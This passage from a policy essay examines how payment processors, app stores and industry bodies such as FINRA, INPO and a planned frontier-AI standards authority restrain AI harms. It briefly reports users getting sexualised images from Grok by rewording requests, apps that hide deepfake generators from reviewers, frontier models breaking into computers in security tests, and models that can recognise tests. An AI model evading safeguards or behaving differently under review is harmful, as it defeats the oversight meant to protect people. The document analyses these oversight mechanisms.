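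Civitai then banned all content that depicts real people. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, a 404 Media article, quotes the company's explanation that specialist payment companies required the change before they would continue talks. 404 Media had repeatedly reported on Civitai's deepfakes, but the company imposed the ban only after it could no longer take card payments. *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, also from 404 Media, reports that a similar site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from processors.

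By October 2025 Civitai had announced a compromise in which Civitai Green, a separate site without adult content, would take credit cards (Civitai, 2025). The main site kept its adult material, which users pay for with a different kind of Buzz. The payment companies had got Civitai to ban images of real people, but adult images of invented people remained available.

### How lawful games disappeared from Steam and itch.io

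The same pressure can remove content that harms nobody. On 11 July 2025, Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving platforms that sold games about rape, incest and child abuse. 404 Media asked the organisations that co-signed the letter whether they had tried to verify its accusations, but got no reply.

Four days later Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks, banks or internet providers. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* quotes the new rule, which gives only "certain kinds of adult only content" as an example, so a game developer can't tell from it what to leave out.

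Responsibility was just as hard to establish. Mastercard said on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game and allowed all lawful purchases. GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025) includes a reply from Valve, which owns Steam, that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly. Valve said it had told the processors that it sold only legal games, but they rejected this argument and cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7. Both accounts may be true, because Mastercard could leave the rule vague and the processors could interpret it as broadly as they needed to feel safe.

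The smaller shop itch.io went further and, on 23 July, removed all adult games from its search and browsing pages without warning their makers. The company said in *Update on NSFW content* (2025) that the campaign had started over one game, *No Mercy*, which itch.io had already banned in April. It began restoring free adult games at the end of July. Paid ones would return more slowly, according to GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025).

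A hypothetical shop shows why a company might remove all its adult games. The shop sells $50 million of games a year, including $2 million of adult games, and keeps 10% of each sale.

- **The processor** keeps 0.5% of sales, so it earns $10,000 a year from the adult games. If it sees a 1% chance that one of them will cost it $2 million in fines and lost business, its expected loss is $20,000. It is better off without the adult games, even if nearly all of them are lawful.
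- **The shop** earns $200,000 from adult games and $5 million in total. If the processor leaves, it risks the whole $5 million. It could check its 10,000 adult games one by one, but at $30 each this would cost $300,000, more than those games bring in.

A larger store has more room to negotiate because its payment processor has more to lose. In a later update quoted in Otaku USA Magazine's *itch.io Shares Partial List of Themes Now Banned from Video Games*, itch.io said it was too small to "push back" as Steam could.

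### Where banned models and code go

After Civitai's ban, users copied more than 5,000 of its models of real people to Hugging Face, or about one in seven if the earlier count of 35,000 is roughly right. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that other copies may remain on users' computers or circulate in private groups, where nobody can count them. Hugging Face bans creating sexual material without consent, but it relies largely on people reporting violations, and someone whose face is in a model may never learn that the model exists.

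Hugging Face does sometimes remove a model. In June 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which its creator had trained on abusive forum posts, but many people already had the files. The developer of DeepNude, a program that undressed women in photographs, withdrew it in June 2019, a day after journalists exposed it, but other people then uploaded copies to GitHub. GitHub removed several of them in July. More than five years later, *Wired* still found over a dozen programs for making such images on GitHub, despite a stricter ban.

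Gatekeepers are more effective against a site that many people use together. MrDeepFakes, a marketplace where customers commissioned deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025 after a service provider it depended on permanently cut it off and it lost data. The software its members used was still available elsewhere, but they lost a large collection of videos and the place where buyers met sellers.

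### Apple's private warning to Grok

In January 2026 users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, demanded that Apple and Google remove the X and Grok apps from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem.

Apple did not comment publicly, but it had already found that X and Grok broke its rules and had asked for a plan to moderate them. Leeman's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk's Grok From App Store* quotes Apple's 30 January letter to the senators. Apple had decided that X was largely fixed but Grok was not, so it rejected Grok's update and warned that it could remove the app. It approved a later version. The public learned of this only in April, when NBC News obtained the letter.

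MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) credits Apple with starting the changes. Apple's threat probably helped, but regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations the same month, so it is hard to separate their effects. NBC found that far fewer sexualized images appeared on X, although some users could still get them from Grok by rewording their requests.

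Pressure on an app may also leave the underlying model unchanged. When the Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates large technology companies, tested the Grok app that spring, the app refused to undress women in images. But another app in Apple's store, which used Grok through xAI's service, produced a topless image on request. Its developer said he had not known Grok could do this, and he tightened his app's filter.

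Apple's decision was fast and applied wherever it sold the app, which no national regulator could have matched. X and xAI are suing Apple and accuse it of unfairly delaying Grok's reviews. Apple denies this, but it kept its decision secret, so outsiders could not use it to judge the accusation.

### Counting "nudify" apps

Grok was one of many apps that could digitally undress people in photos. The Tech Transparency Project published three investigations of these "nudify" apps in 2026: *Broken Promises*, *Dangerous by Design* and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*. For its tests, it used AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist.

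| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it found apps | Searches, plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | Top 10 results for seven search terms | Top 15 results for 14 search terms, from accounts of a supposed 13-year-old |
| Nudify apps in Apple's store | 47 | 18 of 46 results | 135 across both stores |
| Nudify apps in Google's store | 55 (38 were in both stores) | 20 of 49 results | Included in the 135 |
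| Removals by Apple | 28 | 15 | 28 before it received the report, and more afterwards |
| Removals by Google | 31 | 7 | An unstated number |

The group searched more widely each time, so the rise to 135 does not prove that the problem grew. The apps it found in April had 483 million downloads, and those it found in October had 5.5 billion. Broad search terms such as "AI photo editor" probably brought in popular apps that most people use for other purposes. The group's definition is also broad, and includes apps that only put a woman in a bikini. Apple objected that the October tests used older software without its latest parental controls, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026).

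Still, an academic test also suggests that such apps are common. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown manually tested 155 face-swapping apps from the Apple and Google stores and found that 109 could produce a nude image of someone without consent. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* reports that another 16 refused some attempts but not all.

The best evidence that enforcement works comes from apps that the Tech Transparency Project tested twice. DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart all produced nude images in January. By spring none of them did, although they still produced images of a woman in a bikini. Apple also let two apps it had removed in January return after their developers changed them (Arora, 2026, *AI “Nudify” apps are still slipping through Google and Apple’s app stores*). By October both Apple's and Google's app stores were blocking searches for words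 such as "nudify" and "undress". Nobody has measured whether fewer people became victims. Removal also came too late for some victims, because removed apps kept working on phones that already had them.

Developers can deceive reviewers because they know when the review takes place, like a factory that knows the date of an audit. In November *Wired* reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites disguised as language tutors, workout coaches and pet photo editors. Each app contacted a server that controlled whether it showed the ordinary version or a hidden deepfake generator. One trigger for the generator was arriving through a pornographic advertisement on Meta's platforms (Gangwar, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, 2026), so a reviewer who opened the app directly might see nothing wrong. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds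 of AI apps were part of a network* (2026), and said they had complied with its rules when it reviewed them.

Developers have long hidden features from app store reviewers. Clubic's *Apple bannit de l'App Store les fonctions cachées* reports that in a single year Apple found hidden features in 22,000 submissions and removed nearly 59,000 apps that had turned into scams after approval. A store could catch more of these apps by testing them again after approval, using ordinary phones and opening the apps through the developers' own advertisements.

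The Tech Transparency Project suspects that the stores are less vigilant because they take up to 30% of what users pay in an app. The January apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, so the stores' share was at most about $35 million, which is trivial for companies with yearly revenues of hundreds of billions of dollars. It seems more likely that the companies saw little reason to spend more on checking apps until outsiders embarrassed them.

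Apple and Google faced outside pressure over these apps all year. In May a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies' app stores. In July San Francisco's city attorney formally demanded that both companies remove the apps, and Apple removed several. In October Apple added an explicit ban on nonconsensual intimate images to its guidelines, three days after the Tech Transparency Project had asked it for comment. In November the same three senators asked Apple, Google and Meta how they vet such apps, with answers due on 9 December.

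Other politicians can also use app stores' control over apps for their own purposes. In their January letter, the senators complained that Apple and Google had quickly removed apps that let users report sightings of immigration officers because the Trump administration claimed the apps were dangerous. iDrop News' *Is Apple's 'Safe' App Store a Myth?* quotes their argument that those apps, unlike Grok, had not created or hosted anything illegal.

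### Laws that limit gatekeepers, and laws that push them

Some American politicians want to stop financial companies from refusing lawful customers. In January 2021 a federal bank regulator finished a "fair access" rule that would have required large banks to assess each customer's financial risk instead of excluding whole industries. The Biden administration suspended it two weeks later. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to prevent banks from turning customers away because of their politics, religion or lawful business. The Fair Access to Banking Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would extend similar duties to card networks.

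Such a law could have helped Valve, which argued that its games were legal. It might also have forced Civitai's payment processor to keep serving the site. But fair-access rules protect anything lawful, and laws often don't cover a new kind of AI tool until years after people start to misuse it. Legislators who take away the gatekeepers' discretion therefore need to pass their own bans on harmful tools.

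The European Parliament approved a ban on nudify apps in March 2026, with exceptions for invented characters and people who consent, and the final ban applies from 2 December. Britain moved to require technology companies to remove intimate images within 48 hours, according to Cybernews' *Apple tightens App Store rules to keep AI nudification apps out*. The Take It Down Act has given American platforms a similar 48-hour deadline since May 2026 for images that victims report, but this duty does not cover the apps that make them.

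Governments also pressure payment processors and other intermediaries to act when no specific law requires it. In 2025, for example, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to find and remove sellers of deepfake tools. This was close to orchestration, although a letter from 47 prosecutors is more threatening than an ordinary request for help.

Utah and Texas passed laws in 2025 that require app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent for minors, but a federal judge blocked the Texas law that December. Age checks would do little about a nudify app with a false age rating. The stores rely on developers' own descriptions to set ratings, and in April the Tech Transparency Project found 31 nudify apps rated suitable for minors.

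The EU's Digital Services Act addresses the lack of due process by requiring app stores and hosts to give reasons for a removal and handle complaints. Larger platforms must also let users take a dispute to an outside body, though its decision is not binding. The Act does not give merchants the same rights against card networks or payment processors.

### Which AI harms pass through these gates

Gatekeepers have the most power over consumer services that need card payments or a place in an app store. Besides nudify apps, these could include voice-cloning tools for fraud or companion chatbots that encourage self-harm. Gatekeepers also need to be able to see the harm. A reviewer can quickly check whether an app makes fake nudes of people, but can't tell from a chatbot's ordinary answers whether it would help an expert make a biological weapon.

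Frontier developers also use payment processors and app stores to sell subscriptions and distribute phone apps. If an app store removed a popular chatbot, the developer would lose many customers, but the removal would also anger millions of users. The developer could still keep much of its business, because large companies usually pay by invoice and connect to the model through an API. Apple hesitated to remove Grok even when the harm was visible and Apple's rules were clear, so it is unlikely to remove a leading chatbot over a disputed safety test.

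Payment processors and app stores can't stop people from running a downloaded model on their own computers, and a hosting provider can only stop new downloads. An intelligence agency can also install a model on its own machines, and a developer can use its most capable model internally for months before selling it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 during security tests, which involved no payment to refuse or app to remove.

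## Building an industry body that can discipline its members

An app store reviews only the product a developer submits, but an industry body could inspect what happens inside a company before anything goes on sale. Most industries have a trade association, which lobbies for its members and gives them advice. A self-regulatory organisation also makes rules for its members and can punish them.

A trade association can become a regulator only if staying out of it is illegal, or at least expensive. Its inspectors must be able to find breaches that a member would rather hide. Its penalties must start small, because nobody will believe that it would expel a member for filing a report late. A government must also be ready to act if the association doesn't.

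The value of membership limits how severely an industry body can punish its members. Suppose a developer can earn $800 million by releasing a model before it has finished the tests its industry body requires. Membership is worth $300 million to the developer because some large customers buy only from members. If the body fines it $1 billion, the developer can refuse to pay, leave, and still be $500 million better off than if it had waited. But if a law barred non-members from a market worth $20 billion to the developer, it would pay the fine and end up $200 million worse off than if it had waited.

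### FINRA and compulsory membership

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the industry body that oversees American broker-dealers, the firms that trade shares and bonds for customers or for themselves. It took over in 2007 from an association that had policed the industry since 1939. Federal law requires nearly every broker-dealer that serves the public to belong to such a body, and FINRA is the only one, so a firm that leaves has to close its brokerage business.

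FINRA examines each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Its penalties range from censure to expulsion. It expelled 16 firms in 2018 and six in 2019, when it had roughly 3,500 members. Over those two years it also barred more than 700 people from the industry. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, its largest penalty at the time.

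The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The need for such an overseer became clear in the 1990s. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at those prices therefore lost at least $250 to the dealers, instead of perhaps $125. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police these dealers, who were also its members, and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement.

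American courts also expect the state to supervise a private body with this much power. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

### INPO and pressure from fellow chief executives

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has much less formal power than FINRA. American nuclear operators founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* reports that public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, although only one company had had the accident. Another accident anywhere could have closed every operator's plants, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each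 Other*.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other operators, who know from their own plants where to look for problems. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO showed them to the industry's chief executives. Executives whose plants had done badly had to sit through this with the people whose opinion mattered most to them.

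Operators faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer required its members to belong to INPO and used the ratings in setting premiums, and federal liability law made all operators share the cost of a major accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator, could also read INPO's reports and close a plant.

At Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had complained about poor management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment of the company's management to its board, and the top executives soon left. The case suggests that INPO's criticism had far more effect once the NRC had acted.

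Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO deserves only part of the credit, since the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

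Most American electricity companies in the 1980s had a regional monopoly, so a nuclear operator lost no customers by teaching another how to run a safer plant. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers, and one of them might gain business from a rival's accident. An accident at one developer harms the others only if it turns the public or the government against the whole industry.

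### Responsible Care and the missing sanctions

The American chemical industry's association required its members to join Responsible Care, a program in which they promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. But in the 1990s members reported on their own progress, no outsider had to verify the reports, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

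Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 companies, most of which were not members. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity, then compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of the same size in the same industry. Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than average by this measure. After the programme began, they also improved more slowly than companies outside it. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

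Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger complicates this conclusion. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care raised toxic air pollution at members' plants by about 16% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (also 2013), they found that the programme cut accidents by about 69%.

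One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If this is right, a body without sanctions might still help AI developers protect their models from thieves, because a theft would hurt the developer. Such a body would do less to stop a developer from releasing a model that could help someone cause an epidemic.

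In the mid-2000s, the association began to require independent certification.

### From the Frontier Model Forum to a standards authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes technical advice and has helped fund safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to warn each other about weaknesses in their models and about attackers. The forum resembles a trade association for safety work. It has no inspectors and does not fine developers that ignore its advice.

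In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a stronger body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). He took FINRA as his model. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The same month, Claims Journal reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with the industry's help (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

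The companies then went ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports, citing "people familiar with the matter", that the body is planned to operate without government oversight and to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). As of early December, there was no reliable report that it had launched.

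The same unnamed sources explain why the government dropped out. The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed such a regulator. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

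According to 李, SAFA would have several functions:

- It would support independent testing of models before release.
- It would write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made.
- It would certify independent auditors.

The Frontier Model Forum does not certify auditors or set binding rules on incidents, so SAFA could add a good deal. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources.

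The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta or many developers of downloadable models. Meta could come under SAFA's standards later, because SAFA would write the benchmarks for deciding which models are advanced enough to need an assessment. It is unclear how SAFA would make Meta comply, because the planners had not settled the terms of membership and Stan notes that they had not set out any enforcement powers.

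The working group has reportedly considered Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, for a leading post and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as a scientific adviser. The group had not yet contacted some of the people it was considering. Barnes would bring expertise that few others have, but METR might then need a certificate from a body that its founder advises.

### How the plan compares

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and those for SAFA cover only the plan reported in September.

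| Feature | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of staying out | Strong: the firm must close its brokerage business | Strong: the operator loses its insurance | Weak: the company leaves the trade association | Weak: no known cost except to its reputation |
| Inspection | Strong: FINRA's own examiners | Strong: teams with staff from other operators | Weak: companies report on themselves | Partial: certified auditors, and perhaps SAFA's own tests |
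| Graded sanctions | Strong: censure, fines, suspension, expulsion | Partial: bad ratings, higher premiums, letters to the board | None in practice | Undecided |
| State behind it | Strong: the SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | Strong: the NRC can close a plant | Partial: laws limit pollution, but no agency supervises the programme | Weak: no government oversight |

SAFA is modeled on FINRA but lacks the features that make FINRA's penalties hard to escape. As planned, it would be closer to Responsible Care with better audits. It could still be useful in Illinois, whose audit law relies on generally accepted standards that hardly exist yet for AI. A developer that ignored SAFA's standards might one day have trouble showing it had obeyed the law.

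Having few members also makes expulsion difficult. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and its budget barely changes when it expels one. If SAFA had three members that each paid a third of its costs, expelling one would cost it a third of its income, and critics would accuse the remaining two of getting rid of a competitor.

Amodei, whose company is one of the three founders, has since asked Congress for more. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios story, quotes Amodei's 30 November essay: "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

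### When safety cooperation becomes collusion

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. If three carmakers agree to build fewer cars, for example, cars become scarcer and buyers pay more. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could likewise see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output or innovation.

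Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was harmful. Judges also have reason to distrust companies that claim to cooperate for the public good. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on cleaner exhausts to delay the technology. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

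Discipline can also break the law if it shuts out a competitor unfairly. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him a reason or a hearing. Setting standards carries a similar risk. In the 1980s steel companies packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipes for electrical wiring, and the Supreme Court ruled for the plastic pipe maker in its antitrust case.

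An AI standards body could therefore do some things much more safely than others.

| What the developers agree to do | Probable legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about a new way to bypass safeguards | Low | Officials approved similar warnings about cyberattacks in 2014 |
| Write a common test for dangerous abilities, which anyone may use | Low | Each company still decides when to release its models |
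| Refuse to do business with developers that fail the test | Considerable | It could drive out a competitor, especially if that company gets no hearing |
| Train no model above a certain size until next July | High | It limits what customers can buy |

The last kind of agreement is already the subject of a lawsuit. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down on the same day, 12 September, that Amodei published his first essay on the subject and the leaders of the other three publicly endorsed it. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and want to represent all paying subscribers in the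 country.

The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, and executives can praise an essay on the same day without making one. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the lawsuit also alleges earlier talks and cites a July statement in which senior staff at several developers said that no company could slow down alone.

### Do developers need a waiver?

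In the September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". The reaction was mostly hostile. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He also called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

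Others think a waiver is unnecessary. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies could talk about safety without one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports similar views from Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, and from Stanley Woodward, who runs it now. Woodward offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. A company can also describe its plan to the department in advance and ask whether the department would sue.

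The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of cooperation. The 2014 policy on cybersecurity supports Lehane and Kanter on the exchange of technical warnings. But Mondaq says it does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or on release dates, which Amodei also wants. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would not stop private lawsuits, and successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for six months, their losses would total $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million.

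Holland & Knight notes that existing laws for joint research and similar projects offer only partial protection. So the developers can probably write tests and certify auditors without a waiver, but an agreed slowdown would need legal protection. A law that limited every developer's pace would solve this problem, since obeying a law is not colluding with rivals. The subscribers say they do not object to companies asking for such a law.

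### Who should write the rules?

Critics worry that the largest developers would write rules that keep smaller ones out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's proposals for Congress "regulatory capture" because big companies can more easily afford the fixed costs of compliance, according to Ya Libnan. If audits and tests cost $20 million a year, for example, they would take 0.05% of a developer's $40 billion in revenue but 40% of a start-up's $50 million. 李 reports that some people in the industry share this worry about SAFA, especially its effect on developers of downloadable models.

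This objection is weaker if the rules apply only to the most advanced models, because few start-ups can afford to train one. But SAFA's founders would decide which models count as the most advanced. Slowing everyone down also favours whoever is ahead, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei made his proposal when Anthropic was winning.

The opposite danger is that the founders write rules too lenient to restrain themselves. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers alone can't change a company's behaviour. She and her co-authors note in a paper that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights.

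In the developers' favour, Mueller and Yoo's point about companies' superior knowledge is especially strong here, because only a few companies have trained a frontier model. Their staff know which tests a model can recognise and which shortcuts engineers take before a deadline. INPO's inspections benefited from this kind of knowledge, because a visiting operator could notice things that an official might miss. The White House also left the standards to the three companies, so the short-term alternative may be no common standard.

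But the people who know how frontier models work don't have to be the ones who decide how much risk is acceptable. FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry members. SAFA could let developers' engineers design the tests while a board with an outside majority sets the passing score and decides on penalties. Ramzanali and Lenhart would go further and have Congress create a new expert agency. It would need to hire people with the same knowledge, and it could also order Meta to take part.

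## Steering private rule-makers: what governments and international bodies do

Congress has not created such an agency, and few governments employ enough specialists to write detailed rules for frontier AI themselves. Governments can still steer the private bodies that write standards and check companies. Orchestration, which means working through willing intermediaries that a government can't command, gives them several tools for this.

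### The tools of an orchestrator

The European Commission uses most of these tools on the organisations that write AI standards. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* examines the Commission's methods using more than fifty documents and ten interviews. The interviews were off the record, so outsiders can't check every finding.

A government can convene the people whose cooperation it needs. In January 2023 the European Commission set up a forum on standardisation with 55 representatives of governments, standards bodies, industry and civil society. The forum gives the Commission regular access to people who can change standards, though the forum itself can't order changes.

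Setting the agenda means getting other bodies to work on the government's problem, preferably using the government's terms. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission promoted "trustworthy AI". The term then spread to other countries' AI strategies and to the work of ISO and the IEC. However, a standards committee can adopt the term without accepting the Commission's view of what makes AI trustworthy.

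Endorsement gives a private body some of the government's standing. EU law, for example, recognises ISO and the IEC as preferred partners for international standards. Hennessy and Mügge think both bodies could carry on without this recognition but would lose credibility.

An orchestrator can also provide money and expertise, or withdraw them. The Commission and four neighbouring countries help to fund the three official European standards bodies. Their contribution to ETSI, the telecommunications body, fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. Nobody explained the cut publicly, so it may not have been a punishment. Expertise can have more influence than money inside a committee. One Commission official told researchers that knowledge and good arguments, not political pressure, win there.

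Coordination is the tool the EU uses least, and the Commission has complained that member states don't pool their efforts in international standard-setting. The ISO and IEC committee on AI has 51 voting countries, and a draft needs two-thirds of the votes to pass, so 18 EU countries voting together could block a draft that the other 33 supported.

Finally, a government can threaten to change the law. In 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the bodies that represent everyone else, and warned that it would consider new legislation if the European standards bodies did not reform. Under a separate amendment that December, only national standards bodies can make decisions on the standards the Commission requests.

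### Competence or control

Governments tend to choose orchestration when they lack the powers or skills to regulate directly. According to Abbott and colleagues, orchestration also depends on finding capable intermediaries that already have similar goals. An orchestrator benefits from being the recognised leader in its field, because intermediaries could otherwise work with a rival.

Even with a suitable intermediary, a government faces a trade-off between the intermediary's competence and its own control, which the same scholars call the governor's dilemma. A highly competent intermediary is hard to control because the government can't easily replace it. Tight control can make an intermediary less competent, for instance by driving away experts who want to choose their own research.

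Suppose a government worries about ten dangerous abilities, and a new model has all of them. An independent laboratory considers six of them worth testing for and has a 90% chance of detecting each, so on average it finds 5.4. The government then insists on tests for all ten. Some of the best researchers leave, the chance of detecting each ability falls to 50%, and the laboratory finds an average of only five. The government might still prefer testing for all ten if the worst danger is one of the four that the laboratory would have skipped.

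### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7's code of conduct for AI developers comes closest to textbook orchestration. The G7 published it in October 2023, after a process that began at that year's Hiroshima summit. It lists eleven voluntary actions, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations.

The G7 has no permanent staff to check whether anyone follows the code, so it turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD has 38 mostly wealthy member countries and had published its own AI principles in 2019. The G7 countries are influential members, but they can't give the OECD orders on their own.

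The OECD turned the code into a questionnaire and opened it to companies in February 2025. The questions cover how an organisation identifies and manages risks, secures its models, handles incidents, labels AI-made content and supports safety research. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

Twenty organisations took part in the first round, which the OECD published that April. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. About a third were Japanese companies, such as NEC and SoftBank, probably because Japan's government had started the process and promoted it at home. A preparatory school in South Korea also took part, and with entry this open, participating does little to distinguish a company.

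Most answers describe procedures. A developer might write that outside experts attack its models before release, without revealing how many attacks succeed. The answers are also mostly free text, which makes companies hard to compare. But they create a record, so if a company describes a test it never carried out, an employee or journalist can later expose the false statement.

### European standards and who controls them

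The EU uses private rule-makers to fill in a binding law. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and leaves much of the detail to standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. Consultants check whether each finished standard meets the Act's requirements, and the Commission can then list it in the EU's official journal. Regulators presume that a company following a listed standard complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

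Hennessy and Mügge distinguish between authority that the EU grants (delegation) and authority that it enlists (orchestration). CEN and CENELEC can write standards with this legal effect only because EU law gives them the job, which the EU could take away. ISO and the IEC had their authority long before the EU recognised them, so the EU can only enlist them.

In practice the distinction is less clear. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with over 1,000 experts on their AI committee, and the EU has no obvious replacement for them. They can also adopt standards written by ISO and the IEC. About 20 of the 82 AI standards that ISO and the IEC had published or started by November 2025 overlapped with the European programme. As a result, organisations that the EU can't command may write some of the detail of EU law.

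This affects who gets a say. EU law gives recognised groups that represent workers, consumers and small businesses a right to join the European committees. International committees can turn them away, and some have rejected the European Trade Union Confederation.

Once the European bodies have accepted a request, the Commission has no formal right to interfere with a standard's content. But AI standards raise political questions, such as how much bias a system may show, and the Commission says it has been involved in these standards "much more than usual". Standard-setters told the researchers that Commission officials had stepped in when drafts conflicted with the Act. Hennessy and Mügge warn that such tactics could damage the legitimacy of European standards. Some civil society groups worry instead that large technology companies have captured the committee.

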